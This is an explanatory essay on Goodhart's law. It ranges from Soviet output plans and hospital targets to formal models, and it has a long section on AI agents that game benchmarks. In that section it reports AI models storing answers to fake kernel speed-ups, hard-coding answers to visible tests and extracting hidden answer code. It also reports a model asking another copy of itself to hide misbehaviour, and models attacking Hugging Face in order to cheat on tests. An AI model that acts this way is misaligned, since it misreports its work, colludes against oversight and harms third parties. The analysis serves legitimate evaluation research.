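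The timer measures only what happens between its start and its stop. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that agents moved work to places the timer did not cover, or stored the answer during the correctness test and returned it during the timed runs. A kernel written without cheating can also have drawbacks that the timer does not measure. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% had higher peak memory use than the original code, which could make them unusable on a chip whose memory is nearly full.

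Speed-up also depends on the speed of the original. Suppose PyTorch takes 12 milliseconds with its default settings, but 6 after the user adds one line that switches on faster circuits in the chip. A replacement that uses the same circuits and takes 6.5 milliseconds scores 1.85 against the default. It scores 0.92 against the version that practitioners routinely run, which means it is slower than that version. The program is correct and the timing is accurate, but the score of 1.85 comes from a comparison with code that few people would use.

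Zhang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by switching on the faster circuits for the original code. They also tested every kernel on three more sets of inputs: larger numbers, much smaller ones and negative ones. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and the other six models did worse. Most of the fall came from the fairer comparison. On single operations such as ReLU, where shortcuts are easiest, the extra inputs alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17.

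These averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the *n* speed-ups together and taking the *n*th root. If 99 kernels ran exactly as fast as the originals and one was wrongly recorded as 374 times as fast, the geometric mean would be 1.06, while the ordinary average would be 4.73. A few absurd results therefore have a limited effect on a geometric mean, but an unfair comparison can distort it more because it shifts many results at once.

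GPT-5.5 still beat the stronger version of PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. On tasks that combine several operations, GPT-5.5 reached an average of 1.63 in a number format for which PyTorch uses the faster circuits by default. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the models test and revise their code, which an agent would do. Their results show that the usual score exaggerated the models' gains, but they don't rule out AI writing faster kernels.

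### Two warnings from 2025

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe how several language models translated each KernelBench task into a working kernel and then rewrote it over many rounds. They claimed that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186 and 1.34 times on all 250. For a few operations they claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more.

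Other people then found a flaw in the evaluation, and Sakana corrected its claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's statement that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise its results. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common fault of this general type, in which a kernel does nothing but passes because the benchmark reads its output from reused memory.

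Sakana's method could also spread such a fault. In each round, the system gave the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the test, sorted from slowest to fastest, to improve on. A kernel that skipped the work would appear last, as the best example so far. The system also archived successful kernels and gave them to the models as examples for related tasks.

A few false extreme results have little effect on a median, so Sakana's median speedup may have been closer to the truth than its claims of 50-fold speedups. But Zhang and colleagues expect many results from the original KernelBench procedure to look quite different under their fairer comparison, and Sakana's median could be one of them.

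*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar problem with a model that other developers trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, rewarding it for correct and fast kernels. The model sometimes copied the original code instead of writing a kernel. After the developers added strict rules against such tricks, training still raised the share of tasks the model solved correctly from 56% to 82%, and its kernels also became faster.

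METR, which ran the trial with experienced open-source developers, published a study of reward hacking in June 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces one of the study's experiments. METR asked agents to speed up a script for training AI models and varied the wording of the request.

| Wording | Attempts with reward hacking |
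|---|---|
| Original request | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only about 20 attempts with each wording. If so, the difference between 80% and 70% is two attempts, and the 95% could be partly due to chance. But none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. The contractors in Texarkana could argue that they had only agreed to raise test scores. That defence fails once the user has explicitly ruled out shortcuts. The results come from a single task, so they don't establish a general rate, and they come from mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date.

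### How common false gains are in 2026

Newer work gives rates from under 1% to more than 70%, depending on the task, the amount of searching and what the researchers count. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes a study by the same researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which covers 43 kernel tasks and three models from late 2025. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete AI model and measured whether the model trained faster. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster by itself but training was not, or the full test failed.

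Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking, but some may involve no trick. Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of training time and an agent honestly doubles its speed. Training time falls by only 0.5%, which random variation between runs could easily hide. The 73.8% measures how often a gain on the test brought no measurable gain in actual use, and the share of those cases that involved deliberate exploitation is unknown.

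The problem got worse with more searching. Zhao and colleagues compared the share of tasks on which the kernel got faster with the share on which training did. The gap between the two grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. If each step has a 1% chance of producing a false result that passes the test, the chance of at least one is

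1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% after 10 steps, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after 100.

A program that skips the work is usually much faster than one that does it, so a search that keeps the fastest version will tend to keep one that skips the work.

Correctness tests also miss more as programs grow. In SpecBench's main study, agents built 30 kinds of software, from a small text parser to the core of an operating system. They could see tests of each feature, but not a second, hidden set that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but among the worst runs, the gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), instead produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests.

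Scores on visible and hidden tests can also differ when the agent has not used any trick. Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that an AI agent had built under careful human guidance. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The tests that guided its development contained only valid programs.

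Zhang and colleagues found the lowest rate of false gains. After their two corrections, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. They had two AI models check the code of all 453 for shortcuts. The two models agreed on only six suspects, and the researchers confirmed four of them. The check may have missed some, but the result suggests that false gains become rare when tests are harder to fool and the models writing the code can't use the score to revise it.

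Agents that can revise their code still find shortcuts. In August 2026, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reported speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold in early runs of one task, from kernels that returned stored answers after their first run instead of recomputing them. The agents could read the project's whole codebase. The researchers then added rules against such shortcuts to every agent's instructions and kept control of the evaluation, while the agents wrote all the kernel code.

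A figure that large would make most engineers suspicious, and the hardware's limits can sometimes show that it is impossible. If a task requires moving 8 billion bytes and the chip can move 4 trillion a second, no correct kernel can finish in less than 2 milliseconds. But a false speed-up of 1.3 times would pass this check if the original code ran well below the chip's limit.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models do this more often. A June 2026 report by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found more reward hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models (cited in Rogero). In the same report, an AI auditor judged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the software problems it solved. Zhao and colleagues, however, found smaller gaps in stronger models. Both findings could be right, because a stronger model is better at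 solving a task honestly and at finding the answer elsewhere.

### One model, three time horizons

False scores also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task would take a person. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it is not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day and records how consistently the model finishes each one.

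The horizon comes from a curve that relates success to task length. A simple version is

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*b*,

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1, or 50%. Suppose a model completes 75% of two-hour tasks (odds of 3) and 40% of 16-hour tasks (odds of ⅔). The curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 9 hours. Now suppose the model also cheated on another 20% of the 16-hour tasks. If we count those as successes, it completes 60% of them, and the horizon jumps to 54 hours, although no task in the example is longer than 16. A few doubtful results on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate enormously.

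This happened when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
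|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting the attempts as failures is reasonable if the goal is to measure how often Sol does the work as asked. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. If METR leaves them out, it has no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

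METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded from these that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A lower cheating rate in a later model would not necessarily reassure METR, because the model could have become better at hiding its cheating. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

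### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses much the same loop as Sakana's system but has better evidence for its results. Language models propose programs, automated tests score them, and the scores help decide which programs the models are given in the next round (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

One of these programs is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google announced in May 2025 that it had used the rule for over a year, and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The rule was short and simple enough for Google's engineers to read, and they had a year of real jobs in which to notice if it was failing. A trick that works only on a benchmark's sample inputs would be unlikely to last that long.

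AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The new design had to pass checks that it still calculated correctly, and VentureBeat reports that the chip's designers validated it. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind gives the previous best as a method from 1969, which needs 49. Anyone can check the new method by writing out the algebra, without trusting Google or its tests.

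Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. If the kernel now takes 23% less time, it previously accounted for about 4% of training time (0.01/0.23 ≈ 0.04). The 1% figure is the one that matters to Google's costs, though someone who saw only the 23% might expect a much larger saving. The agents in Zhao and colleagues' study often failed to produce this kind of overall gain.

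These improvements look small next to speed-ups of 50 or 1,000 times, partly because engineers and software tools had already optimised much of this code. At Google's scale, 0.7% is still a great deal of computing. But the savings are Google's own figures, which outsiders can't check as they can the mathematics.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger speed-ups. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3×. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

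If a program wastes 98% of its running time, an agent can make it 50 times faster just by removing the waste, so a 52-fold speed-up is not in itself evidence of a trick. Anthropic acknowledges that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers comparisons between models and with the human researcher more informative than the size of the speed-up.

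Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance, so every model faces the same test. The comparison is fair if the checks are sound, but a later model may also be better at finding gaps in them, in which case false speed-ups would account for part of the rise from 3 to 52. Outsiders can't rule this out because Anthropic's essay gives no details of the checks and doesn't mention looking for false speed-ups. A large part of the improvement is probably real, since the models also became much better at other programming tasks over the same year. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up and gives no figure like Google's 1% for how much faster its own models now train.

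## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up is only as informative as the checks behind it, and something similar is true of every number in the earlier cases. The table compares the cases, with two rows for health care because the cost algorithm and the forecasts of nursing stays went wrong in different ways.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Who or what optimised it | What it left out | How the failure came to light | Correction |
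|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet output plans | Goods people could use | Tonnes and roubles of output | Factory directors and local officials | Whether the goods were useful, or even existed | Customers' complaints and party investigations | New indicator in 1965, with little success |
| Four-hour target | Prompt, safe emergency care | Share of patients who left within four hours | Hospital managers and staff | Most aspects of care other than speed | Patient surveys, researchers and a public inquiry | Lower threshold, and later a 12-hour target |
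| Cost scores | Extra care for those who need it most | Predicted cost | A training procedure | Illness that led to little spending | Researchers' comparison of scores with medical records | A better label largely fixed it |
| Nursing-stay forecasts | Care for as long as each patient needs it | Forecast length of stay | An insurer's staff, allegedly | Differences between patients | Journalists, Senate investigators and a lawsuit | Still in dispute |
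| AI use in companies | More useful software | Tokens and merged pull requests | Employees using AI | Value to users, and human review | Press reports and researchers with company logs | Some leaderboards closed |
| AI-written kernels | Programs that run faster in use | Speed-up on a benchmark | AI agents | Correctness on other inputs, and effect on the whole system | Outsiders' checks and stricter tests | Better tests, though agents still find gaps |

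The problem was not visible in the number itself in any of these cases. Soviet reports showed fulfilled plans, and the cost algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The evidence came from people with other information, such as the procurement worker in Ryazan who asked where the meat was.

Faults in a formula or a test were the easiest to correct. Researchers could replace the cost label, and benchmark developers could add negative inputs, without putting anyone's promotion at risk. Soviet planners could also change the unit of a target, but directors' careers still depended on fulfilling the plan, so they looked for ways to meet the new target.

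The cases also differ in how far anyone intended to mislead. Officials knowingly signed for nonexistent meat, whereas the cost algorithm passed over sicker patients without anyone gaming it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky errors. Suppose true quality and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution. Candidates who score 20 points above the mean are then only 10 points above it in true quality, on average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is usually mild because the top scorer still has the highest expected quality.

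Of the cases, the cost algorithm most closely matches a version of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which the proxy depends on something besides the goal. Here, costs also depend on access to care, so a health system that selects patients with high predicted costs partly selects for good access. The match is imperfect because random errors would affect all patients alike, while these errors mainly disadvantage Black patients.

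In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. AI-written kernels fit this variant well. Among ordinary programs that pass a correctness test, the faster one is usually better, but a program that seems to run faster than the chip physically allows must be skipping work. Small false gains fit less well because they fall within the normal range. An agent that deliberately looks for flaws in the test is also closer to an opponent than to a faulty gauge.

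The causal variant occurs when the person in charge changes the system in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, someone may use wind records to choose a site for windmills, then build enough of them there to slow the wind. The nursing-stay forecasts fit one version of this, in which the intervention changes a step between the goal and the measure. Normally a patient recovers, staff then discharge her, and her length of stay reflects her recovery. If the insurer decides the discharge date by ending payment, her length of stay reflects the insurer's decision instead. UnitedHealth denies using the forecasts this way. In the simple model, the intervention does not affect the goal, but ending care early could also slow the patient's recovery.

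In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims break the link between the measure and the goal. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Manheim and Garrabrant call this only a "supposed" event, but Ryazan's officials did something similar when they bought meat elsewhere and delivered it as their own. Employees who ran AI on pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard also fit this variant well. The Soviet case fits less well where superiors preferred not to know. In the model, the regulator wants the true goal and is outwitted, but local party leaders also gained from the false reports.

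Real cases often combine several variants. Some hospitals gamed the four-hour target, which made the figures less reliable, but patients' survival also seems to have improved, an effect that none of the variants describes.

### When only one task earns a reward

The four variants concern a single goal and a single measure, but many of the failures in the table came from a choice between several things people wanted, such as thick and thin steel, or fast emergency care and a clean bed. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks and an employer who can't measure them all equally well. In this model, a strong reward for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones.

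Suppose a nurse willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends 20 hours moving patients through the department and 20 keeping them comfortable, and doesn't mind how she divides her time. Her manager then offers a bonus for each hour spent moving patients. In response, she works 44 hours and spends all of them moving patients.

The manager sees the measured work rise from 20 hours to 44, although the nurse is working only 10% more in total. Patients have lost all 20 hours of comfort. Since the nurse had no preference between the tasks, even a tiny bonus would have moved all her time to the measured work. A nurse who cared about comforting patients would move less of her time, though she would move more if the bonus were larger.

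If patients badly need both kinds of work, the manager would do better to go back to the fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can therefore explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Such wages would puzzle an economist who considered only the measured task.

The model also helps explain how a target can do little damage. Sometimes the same effort serves both tasks, as when a better-organised department treats people faster and makes fewer mistakes. English emergency departments became faster without giving patients fewer treatments, but hospital records include little about comfort or dignity, which staff at Stafford neglected.

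### A proxy that helps and then harms

The shift from help to harm can be worked out exactly in an example from a reader's comment on the online essay *Constructing Goodhart*. Let *x* and *y* be two good things that compete for the same resources, with

*x*² + *y*² = 2.

People want *x* + *y* to be as large as possible. They can measure *x* but not *y*, so they try to increase *x*.

| *x* | *y* | True value, *x* + *y* |
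|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.60 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The best point is (1, 1), worth 2. Raising a low *x* increases the value until *x* reaches 1, then reduces it. The loss is small at first but grows quickly. Going from 1.4 to the maximum raises *x* by only 1% but uses up all the remaining *y*. Anyone watching only *x* would see steady progress throughout.

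Another commenter objected that nobody would choose *x* as a proxy if every rise in *x* meant a fall in *y*. The example becomes more realistic if *x*² + *y*² can be anything up to 2, so that people can start with some resources unused. From (0.5, 0.5), where the total *x* + *y* is 1, they can raise *x* to 1.32 without reducing *y*, which brings the total to 1.82. At this stage *x* looks like an excellent proxy. After that, raising *x* means giving up *y*, and the total falls to 1.41 by the time *y* reaches 0.

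*Constructing Goodhart* argues that most organisations have already used up the easy improvements, because nobody objects to a change with no drawbacks. If so, a new target would force trade-offs from the start. This is plausible for a well-run firm, but the essay offers no data, and some organisations clearly have room to improve. A trade-off can also be worth making. A factory whose perfectionist staff make far too few nails should make more, even if each nail is slightly worse.

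The essay also explains how one proxy can suit some decisions and not others. Suppose a factory's target is the number of nails it makes. Adding machines affects only the number of nails, so the target is a good guide to how many machines to install. The target is a bad guide to the size of the mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but less useful ones. Before using a target to guide a decision, managers can therefore check whether the decision affects anything they want that the target doesn't measure.

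### When a proxy must eventually do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the same problem with any number of good things. In one example, a company that ranks online content wants advertising revenue, good engagement, variety and a healthy community. It wants the sum of the four to be as high as possible, but their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the company maximises only revenue and engagement, it gets about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

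In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general model, the true value *U* rises with each of *L* attributes, and limited resources prevent people from having unlimited amounts of every attribute. The optimiser's formula includes fewer than *L* attributes. They first prove that if the search settles on a final state, every attribute outside the formula ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute in the formula.

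That final state isn't always bad. Suppose *x* + *y* can be at most 5 and people value *x* + 2*y*. Maximising *y* alone gives the best result, because each unit of *x* they give up allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much to them. Similarly, the tonnage target would have done no harm at the steel mill if users had valued a thick sheet more than twice as much as a thin one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then give two conditions under which maximising the proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level one cares to name:

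- For every level *u*, the affordable states worth at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than *u*. The test ignores any minimum on the attributes.
- At least one attribute outside the formula can fall low enough. How low depends on the level *u*.

The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less or takes more resources to produce. The second requires that the neglected attribute can get bad enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere.

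They also identify when a proxy helps at first. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it divided by the resources that takes. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the proxy raise the true value. In the example with two good things, the sensitivities are 1/(2*x*) and 1/(2*y*), so raising *x* helps as long as *x* is smaller than *y*, as the table shows.

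The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. He illustrates this with happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero. They must satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20,

and the true value is *x* + *y*. The condition holds, and maximising happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. That is a loss for people who start at (3, 3), worth 6. But people who start at (2, 2), worth 4, end slightly better off. The condition is too weak to guarantee harm, because it doesn't take account of how far beauty can actually fall. If beauty could fall to −10, the same search would end at a value of about −5.7.

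The compactness condition is also too strong, because it cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the true value to stay between 0 and 1, without changing how the states rank. Maximising happiness still leads people away from the best state, but the condition no longer holds. Whether a proxy does harm should not depend on such a rescaling.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best feasible state always includes more than the minimum of some attribute the proxy leaves out. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result, though it may still improve on the present. Under Actual Balance, some attribute the proxy leaves out is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance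 holds for the people at (3, 3), but not for those at (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is meant to explain, but it is useful because people can often judge whether it holds. A hospital's managers can ask whether perfect waiting times would make up for patients having no water within reach. At Stafford they plainly would not have, so pushing hard enough on the targets was bound to do harm. Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run, so managers can't use them to work out how soon to stop.

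### Rare but very large errors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no random errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, focus on errors. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the gap between proxy and goal. They then examine what happens to *G* as someone selects more and more strictly for candidates with high *M*.

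The result depends on the tails of *G* and *ξ*, meaning how often each takes very large values. In a normal distribution, about one value in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the average, but only one in a billion lies more than six above it. A power-law distribution has a much heavier tail, because doubling a value always makes it rarer by the same factor, such as eight.

The table gives three of their results. They assume here that the size of the gap has nothing to do with how good the candidate is.

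| Goal | Gap | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential (a tail between the other two) | It rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimising a proxy becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between the proxy and the goal, the proxy keeps working very well, because the highest scores mostly come from excellent candidates.

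Suppose an agent writes a million programs whose true quality ranges from 0 to 1, and a timing error adds 300 to the scores of ten of them. If a developer keeps the top 1%, those ten barely affect the average quality of the 10,000 programs she keeps. If she keeps only the top ten, she gets exactly the ten with errors, which are on average no better than programs picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule, that when the gap between a proxy and the goal is heavy-tailed, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal is unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule can be much too cautious. In one of their examples, it would limit selection to the best one in 256, though harm began only at about one in four million.

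In these models, too much selection can lose earlier gains, but it can't make the result worse than a random choice. That can happen only if the gap between the measure and the goal is related to the goal itself, as it is when a program scores well because it skips the calculation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which worse candidates are more prone to extreme errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

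*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two more cases in which the gap and the goal are related. In the case the paper calls benign, both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the gap. The goal then keeps rising, even though its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates falls towards zero. Someone who checks only whether a measure still correlates with the goal could therefore abandon a target that was still doing good.

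In their other case, large errors go with poor candidates, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a very large error is then stronger evidence that the candidate is bad. Once the threshold is high, doubling it divides the expected goal by 4 with one tail, but by 16 with a lighter one. People therefore need to know which candidates have large errors as well as how often those errors occur.

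*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, because measuring the gap between the proxy and the goal would require the goal that the proxy replaces. This is convincing for a goal as broad as satisfying human preferences. For narrower goals, people can often check a sample, for example by running a kernel on new inputs or examining a patient's medical records, which gives them some idea of how the errors behave.

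### The comparison with overfitting

Machine-learning researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, called overfitting. They want a model that does well on new data, but can only train it on the data they have. At first the model improves on both. If training continues, it may start to fit accidental details of the training data, so its errors there keep falling while its errors on new data rise. For instance, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten data points and still swing wildly between them.

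El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as an example of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training data as the proxy. AI agents that pass visible software tests and fail hidden ones behave much like an overfitted model. The agent that wrote a 2,900-line table of answers had fitted the visible tests and learned almost nothing general about writing a compiler.

Researchers detect overfitting by setting aside data they don't train on. They can stop training when performance on that data begins to fall. An organisation can similarly check a target against a measure that affects nobody's pay, such as an anonymous patient survey.

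This is harder than in machine learning because people react to being measured. Once staff learn that managers use the survey to judge them, they have a reason to influence it too. Even in machine learning, data held out in the usual way measure the same thing as the training data, so testing on them can't reveal that a model is predicting the wrong thing, as the cost algorithm was.

The two problems can also call for opposite responses. A much larger model sometimes overfits less than a medium-sized one, because it can fit the training data without behaving strangely elsewhere. There is no similar reason to expect a stronger optimiser to make up for a target that leaves out something people want. For example, a better steelworks with a tonnage target would just make heavy sheet more efficiently.

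### Famous failures and quiet successes

We can't use these cases to estimate how often targets fail, because people are more likely to write about failures than successes. Suppose organisations set 1,000 targets and 50 go badly wrong. If people write about half of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will cover 25 failures and about 10 successes. About 70% of the published cases will be failures, although only 5% of the targets failed.

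Good stories also spread whether or not they are true. The story of the Soviet nail factory began as a cartoon about one gigantic nail, but *Constructing Goodhart* repeats it as an "old story" about huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. Neither version is evidence of what a factory did, though both illustrate the same lesson.

Other failures stay hidden. Harrison thinks most small lies in the Soviet case escaped notice, and most patients whose insurers refused them nursing care never appealed. Companies also publicise their successes, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. The published record is therefore biased both towards and against failures, and we can't assume that the true failure rate is lower than the famous cases suggest.

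To estimate how often targets fail, researchers would need to choose the targets before knowing how they turned out. The star ratings for English hospitals used about 50 kinds of target, and auditing a random sample of them would have been more informative than collecting the worst examples. The five cases can still help explain how targets fail, since one well-documented example can show that a mechanism is real.

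### When targets help

Of these cases, the four-hour target is the best evidence that a target can do good despite gaming. Faster care itself helped some patients, and hospitals could provide it honestly.

Long waits were also a serious problem when the target began. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, speed probably had a high sensitivity, so improving it was worth some loss in other areas. That doesn't justify reducing waits indefinitely. Patients benefited from a four-hour limit, but a two-hour limit could force doctors to make decisions before they had test results.

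The design of the hospital target also limited the damage because, unlike a token leaderboard, it set a level that was good enough. A hospital that reached 95% gained nothing from reaching 99%, so staff could let some patients stay longer when they needed observation.

A target is most likely to help when improving the number by ordinary means also improves what people want, when staff have the time and equipment to make those improvements, and when the pressure stops at a reasonable level. Managers also need separate evidence about the goal. In England, Gruber and colleagues' estimate of the lives saved came only in 2019, almost 15 years after the 98% standard took effect. If the government had first applied the standard to a random selection of hospitals, researchers could have compared death rates within a year or two.

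## Deciding what efficiency should serve

Researchers could judge the four-hour target by counting deaths because almost everyone wants emergency departments to prevent them. Most goals are harder to state. When an efficiency drive makes things worse, some writers blame the pursuit of efficiency itself. Others reply that efficiency just means getting more of what you want from what you have, so the goal must be to blame.

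### The case against efficiency

Stuart Armstrong, who researches the risks of AI, presented the first view in an online essay, *Steelmanning inefficiency*. Steelmanning a view means building the strongest case for it, usually as an exercise by someone who rejects it. Armstrong chose inefficiency because his readers valued efficiency highly. He admitted stretching some arguments too far and adding rhetorical tricks. He later told readers that he could "shred" his central thesis, though he thought many of its individual points were sound.

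Armstrong opens with the danger of a superintelligent AI that pursues its goal without limit, but most of the essay is about ordinary organisations. Maximising efficiency requires a measure of it, and he argues that any measure works only within limits that nobody knows in advance. Exercise, for example, lifts people's mood only up to a point. A measure's designers may know some of its faults, but they soon hand it to others who know only the number and are rewarded for improving it. Some people eventually want the number for its own sake, as he thinks has happened with national income.

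Armstrong adds that measurement can damage skills. Fire commanders, pilots and chess players often recognise a situation and act without comparing every option. If their employers made them justify each decision in writing, he expects they would make worse decisions and eventually lose the skill from disuse. An organisation that puts every resource to use also has no slack for emergencies, like a hospital with nearly all its beds full. A society that permanently commits to one measure can't act on anything it later learns about what is worth wanting.

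Armstrong also objects that supporters of efficiency let no result count against it. If an efficiency drive goes badly, they ask for better measures, stronger incentives or a more capable manager. If the new manager succeeds, they credit efficiency, though she may have relied on ordinary good judgement.

Some of his claims are too strong. He writes that efficiency drives almost never reach their goals without unexpected losses, but he offers no data, and Google's rule for assigning data-centre jobs seems to be a counterexample. He also says that happiness has clearly not doubled along with the economy. A reader asked how he could know this when he had described happiness as so hard to measure.

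### Efficiency by definition

Another reply was that efficiency means achieving as many of your true goals as possible with as few resources as possible, while allowing for uncertainty about both. Spare capacity and stability help people reach their goals, so an efficient plan includes them. Measurement also uses resources, so a school that spent its whole budget collecting data about its pupils would be inefficient because it would have nothing left for teaching.

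Another reader told Armstrong that he had criticised formal efficiency, meaning scores and forms, but not actual efficiency. Armstrong seemed to welcome this. He had deliberately not defined efficiency, and hinted that this omission was the essay's weakest point. He also pointed out that his complaint about supporters who never admit failure has the same fault, because a critic can make it against any defence of an efficiency drive.

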